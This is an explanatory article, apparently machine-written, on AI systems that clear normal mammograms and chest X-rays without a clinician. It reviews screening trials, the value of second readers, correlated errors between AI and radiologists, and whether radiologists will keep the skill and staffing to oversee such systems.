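# AI that clears normal medical scans, and clinicians' ability to oversee it

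## What does it mean to take the clinician out of a normal scan?

In autonomous clearing, an artificial intelligence (AI) system reports a medical scan as normal without any clinician looking at it. So far this mainly concerns two types of scan: chest X-rays, which doctors order for anything from a persistent cough to a check before surgery, and screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays offered to women without symptoms. Certified products now exist in Europe for both, ChestLink for chest X-rays and Vara for mammograms, but AI in radiology is still usually used to assist a clinician who reads the scan anyway. Where an AI system clears scans alone, radiologists (doctors who specialise in interpreting scans) read only the rest. There is much argument but little direct evidence about whether radiologists who no longer see routine cases will remain skilled and numerous enough to catch AI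 errors on difficult ones.

### From the X-ray machine to the report

A woman in England gets her first breast screening invitation between the ages of 50 and 53, and another every three years until she turns 71. A mammographer takes two X-rays of each breast, one from above and one from the side, as *Your guide to NHS breast screening* describes. Two readers, usually specialist radiologists, then examine the images separately, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*. The second reader may or may not know what the first concluded. If they disagree, a third expert or a panel decides, a step that screening services call arbitration. The woman should get a letter within two weeks saying either that she needs no further tests or that the service wants her back for more, which is called a recall. The further tests may include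 a physical examination, more mammograms, ultrasound or a biopsy. Of every 100 women screened, 96 are told they need no further tests and 4 are recalled, and 1 of those 4 has cancer.

Most screening mammograms are normal because screening selects women by age rather than for a suspected problem. In 2024/25 the English programme screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). At two readings per woman, the programme needed about 4.3 million readings before any arbitration.

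A family doctor might order a chest X-ray to find out why a cough has lasted six weeks, or an emergency doctor might order one to rule out a collapsed lung. A radiographer takes one or two images, they join a queue, and usually one radiologist or specially trained radiographer reads them and writes a short report for the doctor who ordered them. Many of these reports say "normal" because doctors often order the test to exclude disease, though the share is high among outpatients and low in intensive care. A normal mammogram shows no sign of one disease, but a normal chest X-ray has nothing wrong in the lungs, the heart, the ribs or the space around them, so a system that clears it must be right about dozens of possible findings at once.

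The pressure to automate comes from a shortage of people to read scans. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* reports that the UK is 32% short of consultant radiologists, equal to 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts a 40% shortfall by 2030. More than a million imaging studies missed the 28-day reporting target in 2024/25. The College blames demand for complex imaging, which has grown by 5.9% a year while the workforce has grown by 3.9%, so normal mammograms and chest X-rays explain little of the shortage. But reading them takes time that some of the same people could spend on the backlog. Vara, which sells AI that clears normal mammograms, argues that screening programmes cannot keep reading every mammogram twice when around 97% are normal.

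### Ten thousand screened women

Several measures describe how well a reader or an AI system does this work, and they are easy to confuse. The table shows them for ordinary double reading without AI, using figures from the control group of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women. The misses and false alarms come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The detection rate of 5.0 per 1,000 comes from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The other figures are calculated from these and rounded to whole women.

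| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 50 | 149 | 199 |
| Reported normal | 18 | 9,783 | 9,801 |
| Total | 68 | 9,932 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the list with the disease, here 68 in 10,000, or 0.7%. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the readers flagged, here 50 of 68, or about 74%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they passed, here 98.5%. The 18 women in the lower left cell had interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one was due. MASAI also counted those diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen.

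Negative predictive value is the share of "normal" reports that are correct, which here is 9,783 of 9,801, or 99.8%. It is the most misleading of the figures, because so few of the women have cancer that clearing all 10,000 without looking at their scans would score 99.3%. A more telling figure for autonomous clearing is how many of the 68 cancers are among the cleared scans, which here is 18.

Sensitivities from two studies are comparable only if the studies counted misses in the same way, which includes how long they waited for missed cancers to surface. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's mammography system on 115,973 NHS mammograms, followed women for 39 months and put the first reader's sensitivity at 43.7%. The gap between this figure and the Swedish one overstates any difference in skill between British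 and Swedish readers, because the British figure is for one reader rather than a pair and a different follow-up counts different cancers as misses.

All these numbers shift with the operating point, the threshold at which a reader or an AI system calls a scan abnormal. In an early simulation, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019) had an AI system score 2,652 mammograms, 653 of them with cancer, from 1 to 10. They then estimated what would happen if every mammogram below a threshold score were reported as normal with no human reading. Clearing scores of 1 and 2 cut the reading by 17%, but no reader would have seen 1% of the mammograms with cancer. Clearing scores of 1 to 5 cut the reading by 47% and raised that share to 7%.

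If 10,000 women were screened and 60 had detectable cancer, the bolder setting would clear about half the scans, including those of about four women with cancer. The roughly 5,000 scans left for people to read would include about 56 from women with cancer, nearly double the original prevalence. These are rough figures from a 2019 system and an artificial mix of cases. Some of the cancers in that mix were found by touch or ultrasound and may never have been visible on the mammogram, so the estimated share of cancers missed may be too high.

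### How readers leave, step by step

Letting AI clear scans on its own is the last step in a gradual handover from clinicians, and most of the good evidence about AI in breast screening comes from earlier steps.

AI's first role is to advise the radiologist, who still reads every scan. Older software marked a region to look at; newer systems also rate how suspicious it is. In Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women, breast cancer detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without, while recall rates were about the same, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. This support does not reliably save time. The Royal College of Radiologists found that among UK departments using AI to help interpret images, 13% reported less work as a result and 15% reported more. One radiologist complained that AI slowed stroke reporting because its findings needed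 checking, were often wrong, and then had to be explained in the report.

The next step is triage, in which the AI's score determines how many people read a scan. In Denmark's Capital Region, AI has sorted mammograms for single or double reading since November 2021. About 70% went to one reader, which cut the reading workload by 33.5%, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. In MASAI, about 90% went to one reader, which cut the workload by 44%. For 10,000 women, reading 9,000 mammograms once and 1,000 twice takes 11,000 readings, compared with 20,000 if all are read twice.

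AI can also replace the second reader. One person and the AI system each read every scan, and people settle the disagreements. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation of this with Google's system. Reading time fell by 32% rather than by half, presumably because people still spend time on disagreements. A British trial called EDITH will compare this arrangement and triage with ordinary double reading in 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), specifies that at least one human expert will look at every image in every group. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) gives the same assurance to women invited to take part.

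However a service combines advice, triage and second-reader replacement, someone still looks at every normal scan, so screening 10,000 women takes at least 10,000 human readings. Autonomous clearing removes that requirement. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* already models this option, comparing double reading with an AI "companion" that replaces one radiologist and a "standalone" system that makes the initial reading with no human reader. Only the standalone system changes which scans radiologists see. Good results from MASAI or Denmark therefore don't automatically apply to scans that no one reads.

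### What there is to oversee

Human oversight of such a system covers three separate tasks, and a service needs skill, staff and time for each. Together, these resources make up its oversight capacity.

The most familiar task is correcting the AI on scans that a person still reads. The system marks a harmless shadow, or gives a low score to a scan with a faint tumour, and the reader overrules it. Because the reader can see the image, correcting the error depends on their skill at reading scans and their willingness to disagree with the AI.

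A radiologist's skill cannot catch a confident false "normal" if the scan never reaches a radiologist. Suppose a woman has a small cancer and the AI system gives her mammogram its lowest score. The report and letter go out as normal, and her next appointment is three years away. Skill at reading scans can help only if someone audits the system by retrieving cleared scans and having people read them.

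Without an audit, the error is discovered when the woman finds a lump or a later screen detects the cancer. The NHS reviews the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers. *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers* describes those reviews as particularly valuable for teaching readers, but they come too late to help the woman concerned. Chest X-rays generally lack even these checks, because there is no next screening round and no routine count of missed findings.

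Auditing also takes a lot of work. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues estimated about 0.3 cancers per 1,000 scans in their most cautiously cleared group. At that rate, an auditor would read about 3,300 scans, on average, for each cancer among them, and would then have to recognise it. They illustrated one low-scoring cancer, which all six radiologists who read the scan had missed.

The remaining task is to take over when the AI fails or the service withdraws it. Vara describes monitoring software that returns a site to full radiologist reading whenever its performance signals leave set limits. Such signals do change in practice. When researchers installed Google's system at 12 NHS sites, the mix of images differed enough from the test data that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold. A return to full reading requires enough radiologists to do it. If a service had let AI clear half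 its mammograms and cut its staff to match, the human workload would double on the day it switched the AI off, and the remaining radiologists would be too few to handle it, however skilled they were.

### The worry and its rival

The case against removing readers from routine scans is short:

1. Catching AI errors on hard scans takes expertise.
2. Readers build and keep that expertise through routine practice, most of it on normal scans.
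3. Autonomous clearing takes the routine practice away.

So the more scans a service clears with AI, the less able its staff become to oversee the AI where oversight matters most. This could happen through deskilling, in which experienced readers lose an ability they once had, or through never-skilling, in which trainees never acquire it because AI did the work they would have learned from. Researchers have looked for deskilling among doctors who use AI in colonoscopy.

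The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. The NHS acts as though practice matters. Its *Guidance on reporting breast images from home* requires readers to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. At England's detection rate, a reader at that minimum sees about 45 cancers and 4,955 other scans. But the minimum doesn't establish that the 4,955 other scans are what teach readers. If AI cleared half the scans, cancer would be nearly twice as common in the rest, and someone who read 5,000 of those would see more than 80 cancers a year. However, there would be enough readings for only about 430 people to meet the minimum, compared with about 860 for England's full 4.3 million readings.

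The opposing view is that readers may do better if they no longer have to read the scans least likely to show anything. Cancers are rare in screening, and Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues name that rarity as one reason readers miss tumours that are visible on the film. Reading fewer scans may also leave time for audit, teaching or the CT backlog. In *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, Murphy reports that French researchers favour their triage tool, which rated 76.6% of mammograms low-risk, partly because radiologists could concentrate on higher-risk cases. The researchers also concede a small, measurable risk of missed cancers, and they propose removing only the second reading.

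This view is also weak on what happens to the freed hours. UK hospitals already send many scans, including some of the simpler ones, to outside reporting companies. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that this may leave trainees with fewer suitable scans to learn on and consultants with a harder, more tiring mix, and 55% of the clinical directors it surveyed worry about lost training opportunities. These are opinions about outsourcing, and nobody measured anyone's skill, but they do describe a service that gave away easy work without the staff who read its scans feeling any relief.

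The 2019 simulation assumed that radiologists would judge each remaining scan exactly as they had before, so it didn't test whether their judgment would change. The worry is that they would get worse over the years, while the rival view is that they would get better, perhaps immediately. Both could be right if the improvement came first and the decline later.

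## What does a second reader add, and can AI take that place?

Long before AI could clear a scan, screening services debated a smaller reduction in human reading, from two readers to one. The debate led to good data on what a second reader finds and costs, and AI has to meet that standard if it takes over one of the two readings. How much the AI helps depends on whether it misses the same cancers as the person it works with.

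### How two readings become one result

In England the second reader can often see what the first decided. The reporting software has a setting that hides the first opinion behind the word "Entered", and a second reading done this way is called "blinded". *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 1.1 million women from 43 English centres and found that only 34% of second readings were blinded.

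Seeing that a colleague wants to recall a woman seems to make second readers more likely to recall her, but seeing a colleague's all-clear has no visible effect. Among women at their first screen whom the first reader wanted to recall, second readers agreed about 75% of the time when they could see that decision and about 70% when they could not. When the first reader had passed the scan, second readers recalled 2.3% of women whether or not they could see the decision.

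When a second reader follows the first reader's suspicion, the two usually bypass arbitration because they agree on a recall, and a doubtful finding then goes unchallenged. The service recalled 3.96% of women when second readers were blinded to the first reader's opinion and 4.16% when they weren't, and found about the same number of cancers either way. Some of that gap probably reflects differences between centres, because first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, even though they gave their opinions before the second reader did.

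*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2018) examined the effect of a second reader and arbitration on recalls. It used a year of data on 805,206 women from 33 of the 46 centres in CO-OPS, an English trial of whether changing the order in which readers see scans makes them more accurate. Across the trial, a third reader settled disagreements at 13 centres, and a group of two or more did so by consensus at the rest. Out of every 10,000 women, the first reader wanted to recall 476. Recalling everyone whom either reader suspected would have raised that to 619. Arbitration reduced it to 408, fewer than the first reader alone would have recalled.

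Second readers also found more cancers. Of the 7,055 cancers in the data, only the second reader spotted 627 (8.9%), or about one for every 1,280 second readings. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) gives an average reading time of 59 seconds. At that rate, finding each extra cancer takes about 21 hours of reading, not counting time spent on arbitration.

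The importance of those extra cancers is disputed. About 31% of them were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, compared with 22% of the rest. The invasive ones were smaller on average (14.2 mm against 16.7 mm) and tended to be lower grade. Finding a small cancer early may save a woman's life, or it may mean treating her for something that would never have harmed her, which is called overdiagnosis. Researchers can't tell the two apart from screening records.

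The comparison has another weakness, which almost every study of removing a reader shares. Nobody in CO-OPS read alone, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the first reader's decisions to estimate what would have happened if the process had stopped there. Yee reports in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* that they warned a lone reader might behave differently from one who knows a colleague will look next. A lone reader might take more care, or recall more women to be safe.

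Studies elsewhere mostly agree that a second reader finds more cancers, but the effect on recalls depends on how a service handles disagreement between readers. In a Dutch study of 99,013 screens, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the service recalled a woman if either reader suspected cancer. Double reading found 82 more cancers and produced 530 more false alarms, raising detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens and false alarms from 23.4 to 28.7. Taylor and Potts (2008) pooled 17 comparisons of double and single reading in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*. Overall, double reading raised both detection and recalls. With arbitration, it raised detection (the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.02 to 1.15) and lowered recalls (0.92 to 0.96).

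It also matters who the second reader is. In another Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, eight radiologists worked in 28 different pairings, and double reading with consensus raised average sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%. Second readers found 37 cancers that the first had missed, and the two breast specialists among the eight radiologists found 25 of them. If that pattern is general, much of the value of double reading comes from the chance that one of the two readers is very good. A screening service that replaces one reader with AI might be replacing a specialist or a weaker colleague, and average sensitivity doesn't show which.

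### Why American women get one reader

Double reading is standard in Europe, while single reading is the norm in the United States, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. The most likely reasons are that the United States has no national screening programme and that each clinic would have to pay for its own second reader.

A Spanish study of 28,636 women, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, gives payers a reason to doubt that a second reader is worth the cost. Double reading found 148 cancers and single reading would have found 137, a difference in detection rate that could easily be due to chance. If the difference was real, each extra cancer took about 2,600 second readings, twice as many as in England. However, sensitivity was 94.8% with double reading and 87.8% with single reading, a statistically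 significant difference, so the study doesn't show that the second reader is useless.

Cheaper methods can provide some of the benefit of a second reader. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* reports an editorial in which Solveig Hofvind and Christoph Lee suggested that regular informal meetings to review cases could make American screening more accurate. Another candidate was computer-aided detection (CAD), software sold from the 1990s that marked suspicious spots for a radiologist to check. Taylor and Potts also pooled ten studies of CAD and found no significant increase in cancers detected, while recalls rose by roughly 10%.

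A large English trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), had more favorable results for the software. Most of the 31,057 women had their films read both by two readers and by a single reader with CAD. Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with CAD found 198. The recall rate was slightly higher with CAD, at 3.9% against 3.4%.

The two methods found nearly the same number of cancers, but some of the cancers were different. If the 227 cancers are those that at least one method found, as the design implies, then double reading found 29 that the single reader with CAD missed, and the single reader with CAD found 28 that double reading missed. A service that switched methods would have kept about the same detection rate but missed cancers in different women.

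### When both readers miss the same cancer

A second reader helps only with cancers the first reader missed, so what counts is how far their mistakes overlap. Suppose one reader misses a share m1 of cancers and the other misses a share m2. The share that both miss is

m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

The first term, m1·m2, is the chance that both readers miss a cancer if their errors are independent. The second term accounts for the correlation between their errors, r, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both readers miss exactly the same cancers. The square root is the product of the two readers' standard deviations, because a yes-or-no event with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1−m)). Multiplying that product by r gives the covariance.

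If two readers each miss a quarter of cancers, m is 0.25 for both. With independent errors, about 6% of cancers (0.25 × 0.25) get past both readers. If r is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.1875, which raises that share to about 16%. Out of 100 cancers, the first reader misses 25. The second reader catches about 19 of those if the errors are independent, but only about 9 if r is 0.5.

An AI system's own accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value as a second reader. A mediocre system that makes different mistakes from the radiologist could add much more than a very accurate one that misses the same faint tumours.

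There are good reasons to expect AI and radiologists to miss some of the same cancers. Some tumours aren't visible on the mammogram, or grow after it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. For 82 of the women (69%), they could see no sign of cancer even in hindsight. AI also learns largely from human work. Developers train these systems on radiologists' reports and markings as well as on biopsies, and patients normally have a biopsy because somebody noticed something suspicious.

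However, AI seems to find something suspicious on many scans that human readers pass as normal. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the AI system Transpara gave its top score of 10 to about 45% of the mammograms that preceded interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, only about a tenth of all mammograms scored that high.

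We can roughly estimate r from a German study. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, had two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 women without seeing the AI's results, while Transpara scored the same images. Anything that a radiologist or the AI flagged went to a consensus meeting. Together, the radiologists and the AI found 115 cancers.

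The middle column of the table uses those 115 cancers, which don't include any that all three readers missed. Those missed cancers are the shared errors that r is meant to measure. The right-hand column adds an assumed 35 cancers missed by all three. This number was chosen so that two radiologists find 70% of all cancers, about the rate Lehnen and colleagues quote for the German programme in 2011–2016. The values of r are calculated from the counts.

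| | The 115 cancers found | 150 cancers, if all three missed 35 |
|---|---|---|
| An average radiologist misses | 27 (23%) | 62 (41%) |
| The AI misses | 13 (11%) | 48 (32%) |
| Two radiologists both miss | 10 (9%) | 45 (30%) |
| A radiologist and the AI both miss | 4 (3%) | 39 (26%) |
| r between two radiologists | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| r between a radiologist and the AI | 0.06 | 0.56 |

On the found cancers alone, the AI's errors look almost independent of a radiologist's, which would make it an ideal partner. That advantage disappears when the unseen cancers are added. The right-hand column may be too pessimistic, since the AI could have flagged some of those 35 only for the consensus meeting to dismiss them. If it had flagged ten, r between radiologist and AI would be about 0.4. None of these values is very reliable, because the numbers are small and the 35 is a guess. But showing that AI and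 human errors are independent requires follow-up long enough to count the cancers that everyone missed, which this study didn't have.

The AI and the radiologists also missed different kinds of cancer. Nine of the ten cancers that only the AI found were invasive, and all nine were of a slow-growing type. Four of the 13 that the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the three markers most drug treatments target. The whole study included only 12 triple-negative cancers, so this difference could be due to chance. In one case, a 65-year-old woman had a fast-growing triple-negative tumour, but the AI gave her mammogram a score of 2 out of 10. One of the two radiologists also missed the tumour, and the other saw it. A service that automatically cleared low-scoring mammograms would have told her that hers was normal.

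### Trials that take one reader away

Gommers and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that AI can stand in for a second reader. In the AI group of their randomised trial, MASAI, one radiologist read the mammograms that the software scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which would rise if screening had got worse. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that interval was just below the limit of 1.20, so the AI arrangement met the trial's standard, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75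 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but these differences were not formally tested.

Sensitivity was clearly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was the same. But sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if the number missed stays the same, so the gain needs careful interpretation. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, much less than the 1.4 increase in cancers found at screening. Some of the remaining extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screen, and some might never have caused harm, but two years of follow-up isn't enough to distinguish them.

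MASAI also used AI both to decide how many people read each scan and to show them where to look. The trial therefore supports replacing a second reader with this combination, but it doesn't show that the second reader added nothing. A lone radiologist without the AI's marks might well do worse.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, separated the roles more cleanly by having two radiologists and an AI system read the same women's mammograms. The researchers could therefore compare combinations of readers without differences between groups of women affecting the results. One radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). Recalls fell by 4%, according to De Vries and colleagues.

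AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (0.93 to 1.04), but people still decided which women to recall. Lehnen and colleagues describe a design in which scans above the AI's threshold went to a consensus discussion, so "AI alone" means that only the AI chose which scans people discussed. This resembles autonomous clearing, except that two radiologists still read every scan and the people in the discussion had the benefit of full daily practice. The comparison also counts only cancers found at screening, so it leaves out any that the AI and the radiologists all missed.

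GEMINI, which de Vries and colleagues ran in the NHS in Aberdeen, was partly a live test and partly a simulation. Two people read each of 10,889 women's mammograms as usual, without seeing the AI's result. Staff then looked again at the 1,345 cases that the AI had flagged for recall and the readers had passed. They recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration, where people had considered the scans and decided against recall.

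That part of GEMINI added work, and the savings come from simulation. De Vries and colleagues modelled 17 ways to use the AI. In their main one, the AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first reader that a scan is normal, and staff still review the extra scans it flags. This would find 10.4% more cancers than routine reading, with about the same number of recalls. It would cut human readings by 31% if one person reviewed each disputed scan, and by 19% if three did.

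De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation assumes readers perform the same whatever their workload. They also could not yet count interval cancers. In practice, a coding error that ended sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and the AI's exclusion rules removed another 1,260 women. None of these women were worse off, because two people were reading every scan.

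### PRAIM and the scans tagged normal

In the German PRAIM study, which is much larger than any of these, two radiologists still read every scan, and the software advised one or both of them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 119 radiologists at 12 sites, who detected one more cancer per 1,000 women with AI than without.

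PRAIM was observational, and the radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI software. Some read the scans tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a zoom function that helps with difficult images. This shifted cancers into the comparison group, so Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan and weight the data to correct for it. Before weighting, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, so more than half of the reported gain comes from the correction. Their checks support the correction, including a placebo comparison that came out close to zero, as it should, but this is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. Of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000, 0.6 were DCIS, and the increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance.

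The software tagged the least suspicious scans as normal. It also had a "safety net" that alerted a radiologist who was about to pass a scan the software had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of these alerts, and 204 of the women whose scans were involved turned out to have cancer. The other radiologist reading each scan might have caught some of these cancers without the alert.

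The AI tagged 262,055 scans, or 56.7%, as normal. A person still read every one, taking a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for scans with neither a tag nor an alert. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans, or about 1 in 7,700. In the comparison group, they found 25 among 107,164 tagged scans, or about 1 in 4,300. A "normal" tag may make people look less carefully, which would be worrying, given that a human colleague's all-clear had no such effect in England. But the counts are tiny, and the radiologists' habit of switching software makes them harder to interpret, so the difference is worth investigating but doesn't establish that the tag had this effect.

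Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, against 17.6% with everything read, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Detection would have changed little because leaving the tagged scans unread would have missed 20 known cancers, while the safety net, which works only on scans that somebody reads, was involved in finding 204.

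The "known" cancers in tagged scans are only those a radiologist found, because PRAIM hadn't yet followed women for long enough to count interval cancers. If both readers glanced at a tagged scan for 16 seconds and missed a tumour, the scan counts as a correct "normal". Like the 2019 simulation, the calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as before. It is a useful estimate of the detections a service would lose on the first day. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports a Spanish trial, AITIC, that actually left about two-thirds of mammograms unread.

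### AI beside a single reader

Where only one clinician reads each scan, there is no second reader for AI to replace, and the evidence is mixed on how much AI adds. At Johns Hopkins in Baltimore, Emily Ambinder and colleagues compared 21,630 women screened before the clinic adopted the AI tool Transpara with 24,520 screened afterwards. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* that cancer detection went from 6.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 and recalls from 12.3% to 12.8%. Neither change was statistically significant.

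AI may still have helped. The study had roughly 145 cancers in the earlier period and 171 in the later one. A rough calculation from those counts gives a range from about 17% fewer cancers found with AI to 30% more, which includes gains as large as those in PRAIM and even MASAI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the Korean AI-STREAM study, also in a single-reader setting, detection was 13.8% higher with AI support and recalls didn't change significantly. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Shows AI-Aided DBT Bolsters Cancer Detection*, also reports higher detection in a retrospective American study of more than 100,000 exams.

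Differences in who read the scans may explain part of the disagreement. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports another American study in which the benefits were concentrated among general radiologists, and breast specialists showed no significant change in detection. That fits the older Dutch result, where specialists accounted for most of what second readers found. If AI mainly brings weaker readers closer to the level of good ones, a trial in a specialist centre will show little benefit, and the AI's apparent benefit may grow in a service whose own readers are getting weaker.

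In the Johns Hopkins data, the AI rated 61.3% of exams (roughly 15,000) as low risk, and radiologists found eight cancers among them, six of them invasive. Letting the AI clear those exams alone would have spared radiologists from reading them but would have missed the eight cancers.

### Removing the last reader, and waiting

There is good evidence that one radiologist with AI can match two radiologists at finding cancer, at least in Swedish screening and over a couple of years. This doesn't show that AI can replace the remaining radiologist too, because the formula for shared errors also applies to removing that person. When AI replaces a second reader, a cancer is missed only if both the AI and the remaining radiologist miss it, or if arbitration dismisses it. When AI clears a scan alone, its misses are final. Among the 115 cancers in the German study, the first arrangement gives 4 misses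 and the second gives 13.

Some of those 13 had scores just under the threshold, so a service that cleared only the lowest scores would miss fewer. The reduction depends on the system and where its threshold is set, and trials in which people read every scan can estimate it only from the cancers those people found.

The trials provide even less evidence about how AI affects radiologists' skill. MASAI recruited women between April 2021 and December 2022, and PRAIM collected its data over 20 months. The radiologists had trained and practised for years without modern AI. Eisemann and colleagues describe PRAIM's study period as a learning phase and expect that the way radiologists work with the software may change. The trials test the arrangement well, but they are a poor test of its effect on staff because they started with experienced radiologists and ended before those radiologists could lose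 much skill.

Longer follow-up alone wouldn't solve this. MASAI randomised women and compared interval cancers between the two groups. If the same radiologists read for both groups and slowly lost skill because of the AI, results would worsen in both, and the comparison wouldn't reveal the loss.

EDITH, the British trial of AI triage and AI second reading, began in November 2026 and is due to run for three years at a cost of £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported plans to test five AI systems, so the trial should show whether good results depend on which system is used. The ISRCTN registry lists a cost comparison among the trial's aims, which may help settle the argument about what a second reader is worth.

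But EDITH randomises by clinic day, so all the women who attend a given clinic on a given day get the same kind of reading, and the next clinic may get another. This allows a fair comparison of the three arrangements. It also means that staff at one centre will probably read for all three, some days with AI and some days without. They will lose less unaided practice than they would in a service that had switched completely to AI, and any change in their skill will affect every group.

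Screening services are adopting AI before this question has been answered. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says that many Swedish regions have already started to use AI-supported screening. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, says it is rather easy to start, since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. Those regions could supply the missing evidence, but only if someone tests their radiologists without AI now and retests the same people in several years.

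## Which AI systems may clear scans alone, and under what rules?

A clearing system acts on its own scores, unlike the AI in the screening trials, which scored mammograms for people to act on. ChestLink and Vara's system are both certified in Europe to clear scans this way, but certification only lets a company sell its system. Very few clinics seem to let such a system send out reports that no clinician has checked.

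### From image to automatic report

The decision takes five steps:

1. The software checks that the scan is of a kind it may judge and that the image is good enough. If the X-ray cuts off the bottom of a lung, it should go to a person.
2. It searches the image for signs of disease and gives it an abnormality score.
3. It compares the score with a threshold, set low so that very little disease falls below it.
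4. If the score is below the threshold, the software issues a normal report and no clinician looks at the image.
5. Everything else joins the radiologists' queue.

The first step matters because AI can give a confident score to an image it should never have scored. The AIX-COVNET Collaboration's *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes automatic checks for such images, which the group developed and tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries. Exclusions can add up, as they did in GEMINI, but strict checks add reading time without reducing safety as long as a person reads the rejected scans.

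ChestLink, the system for chest X-rays, looks for 75 kinds of abnormality, including oedema and tuberculosis, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*. It then either classifies the patient as what Oxipit, the Lithuanian company that developed it, calls "healthy with high confidence", or reports that it can't rule out disease. Many healthy people get the second result.

Software sends many normal chest X-rays to a radiologist because healthy chests vary. It can rate an old scar or a skin fold as more suspicious than a small tumour half hidden behind a rib, so the scores of normal and abnormal scans overlap. A threshold low enough to catch nearly every tumour therefore also flags many healthy people. In a Danish study from 2023, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ChestLink flagged 99.1% of abnormal X-rays but could clear only 120 of the 429 normal ones. Most of the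 patients had something abnormal, so those 120 were only 7.8% of all the X-rays.

The share of scans a system clears is roughly the share that are normal times the share of those it can clear. Both factors vary a lot between places. The table compares the Danish results with company figures for two Lithuanian clinics, taken from Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation* and one of its case studies. The 65% and the two minimums are calculated from the published shares.

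| | X-rays that are normal | Normal X-rays cleared | All X-rays cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish study | 28% | 28% | 7.8% |
| Kaunas clinic, all chest X-rays | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| Šeškinė clinic, occupational checks | at least 80% | at least 80% | about 80% |

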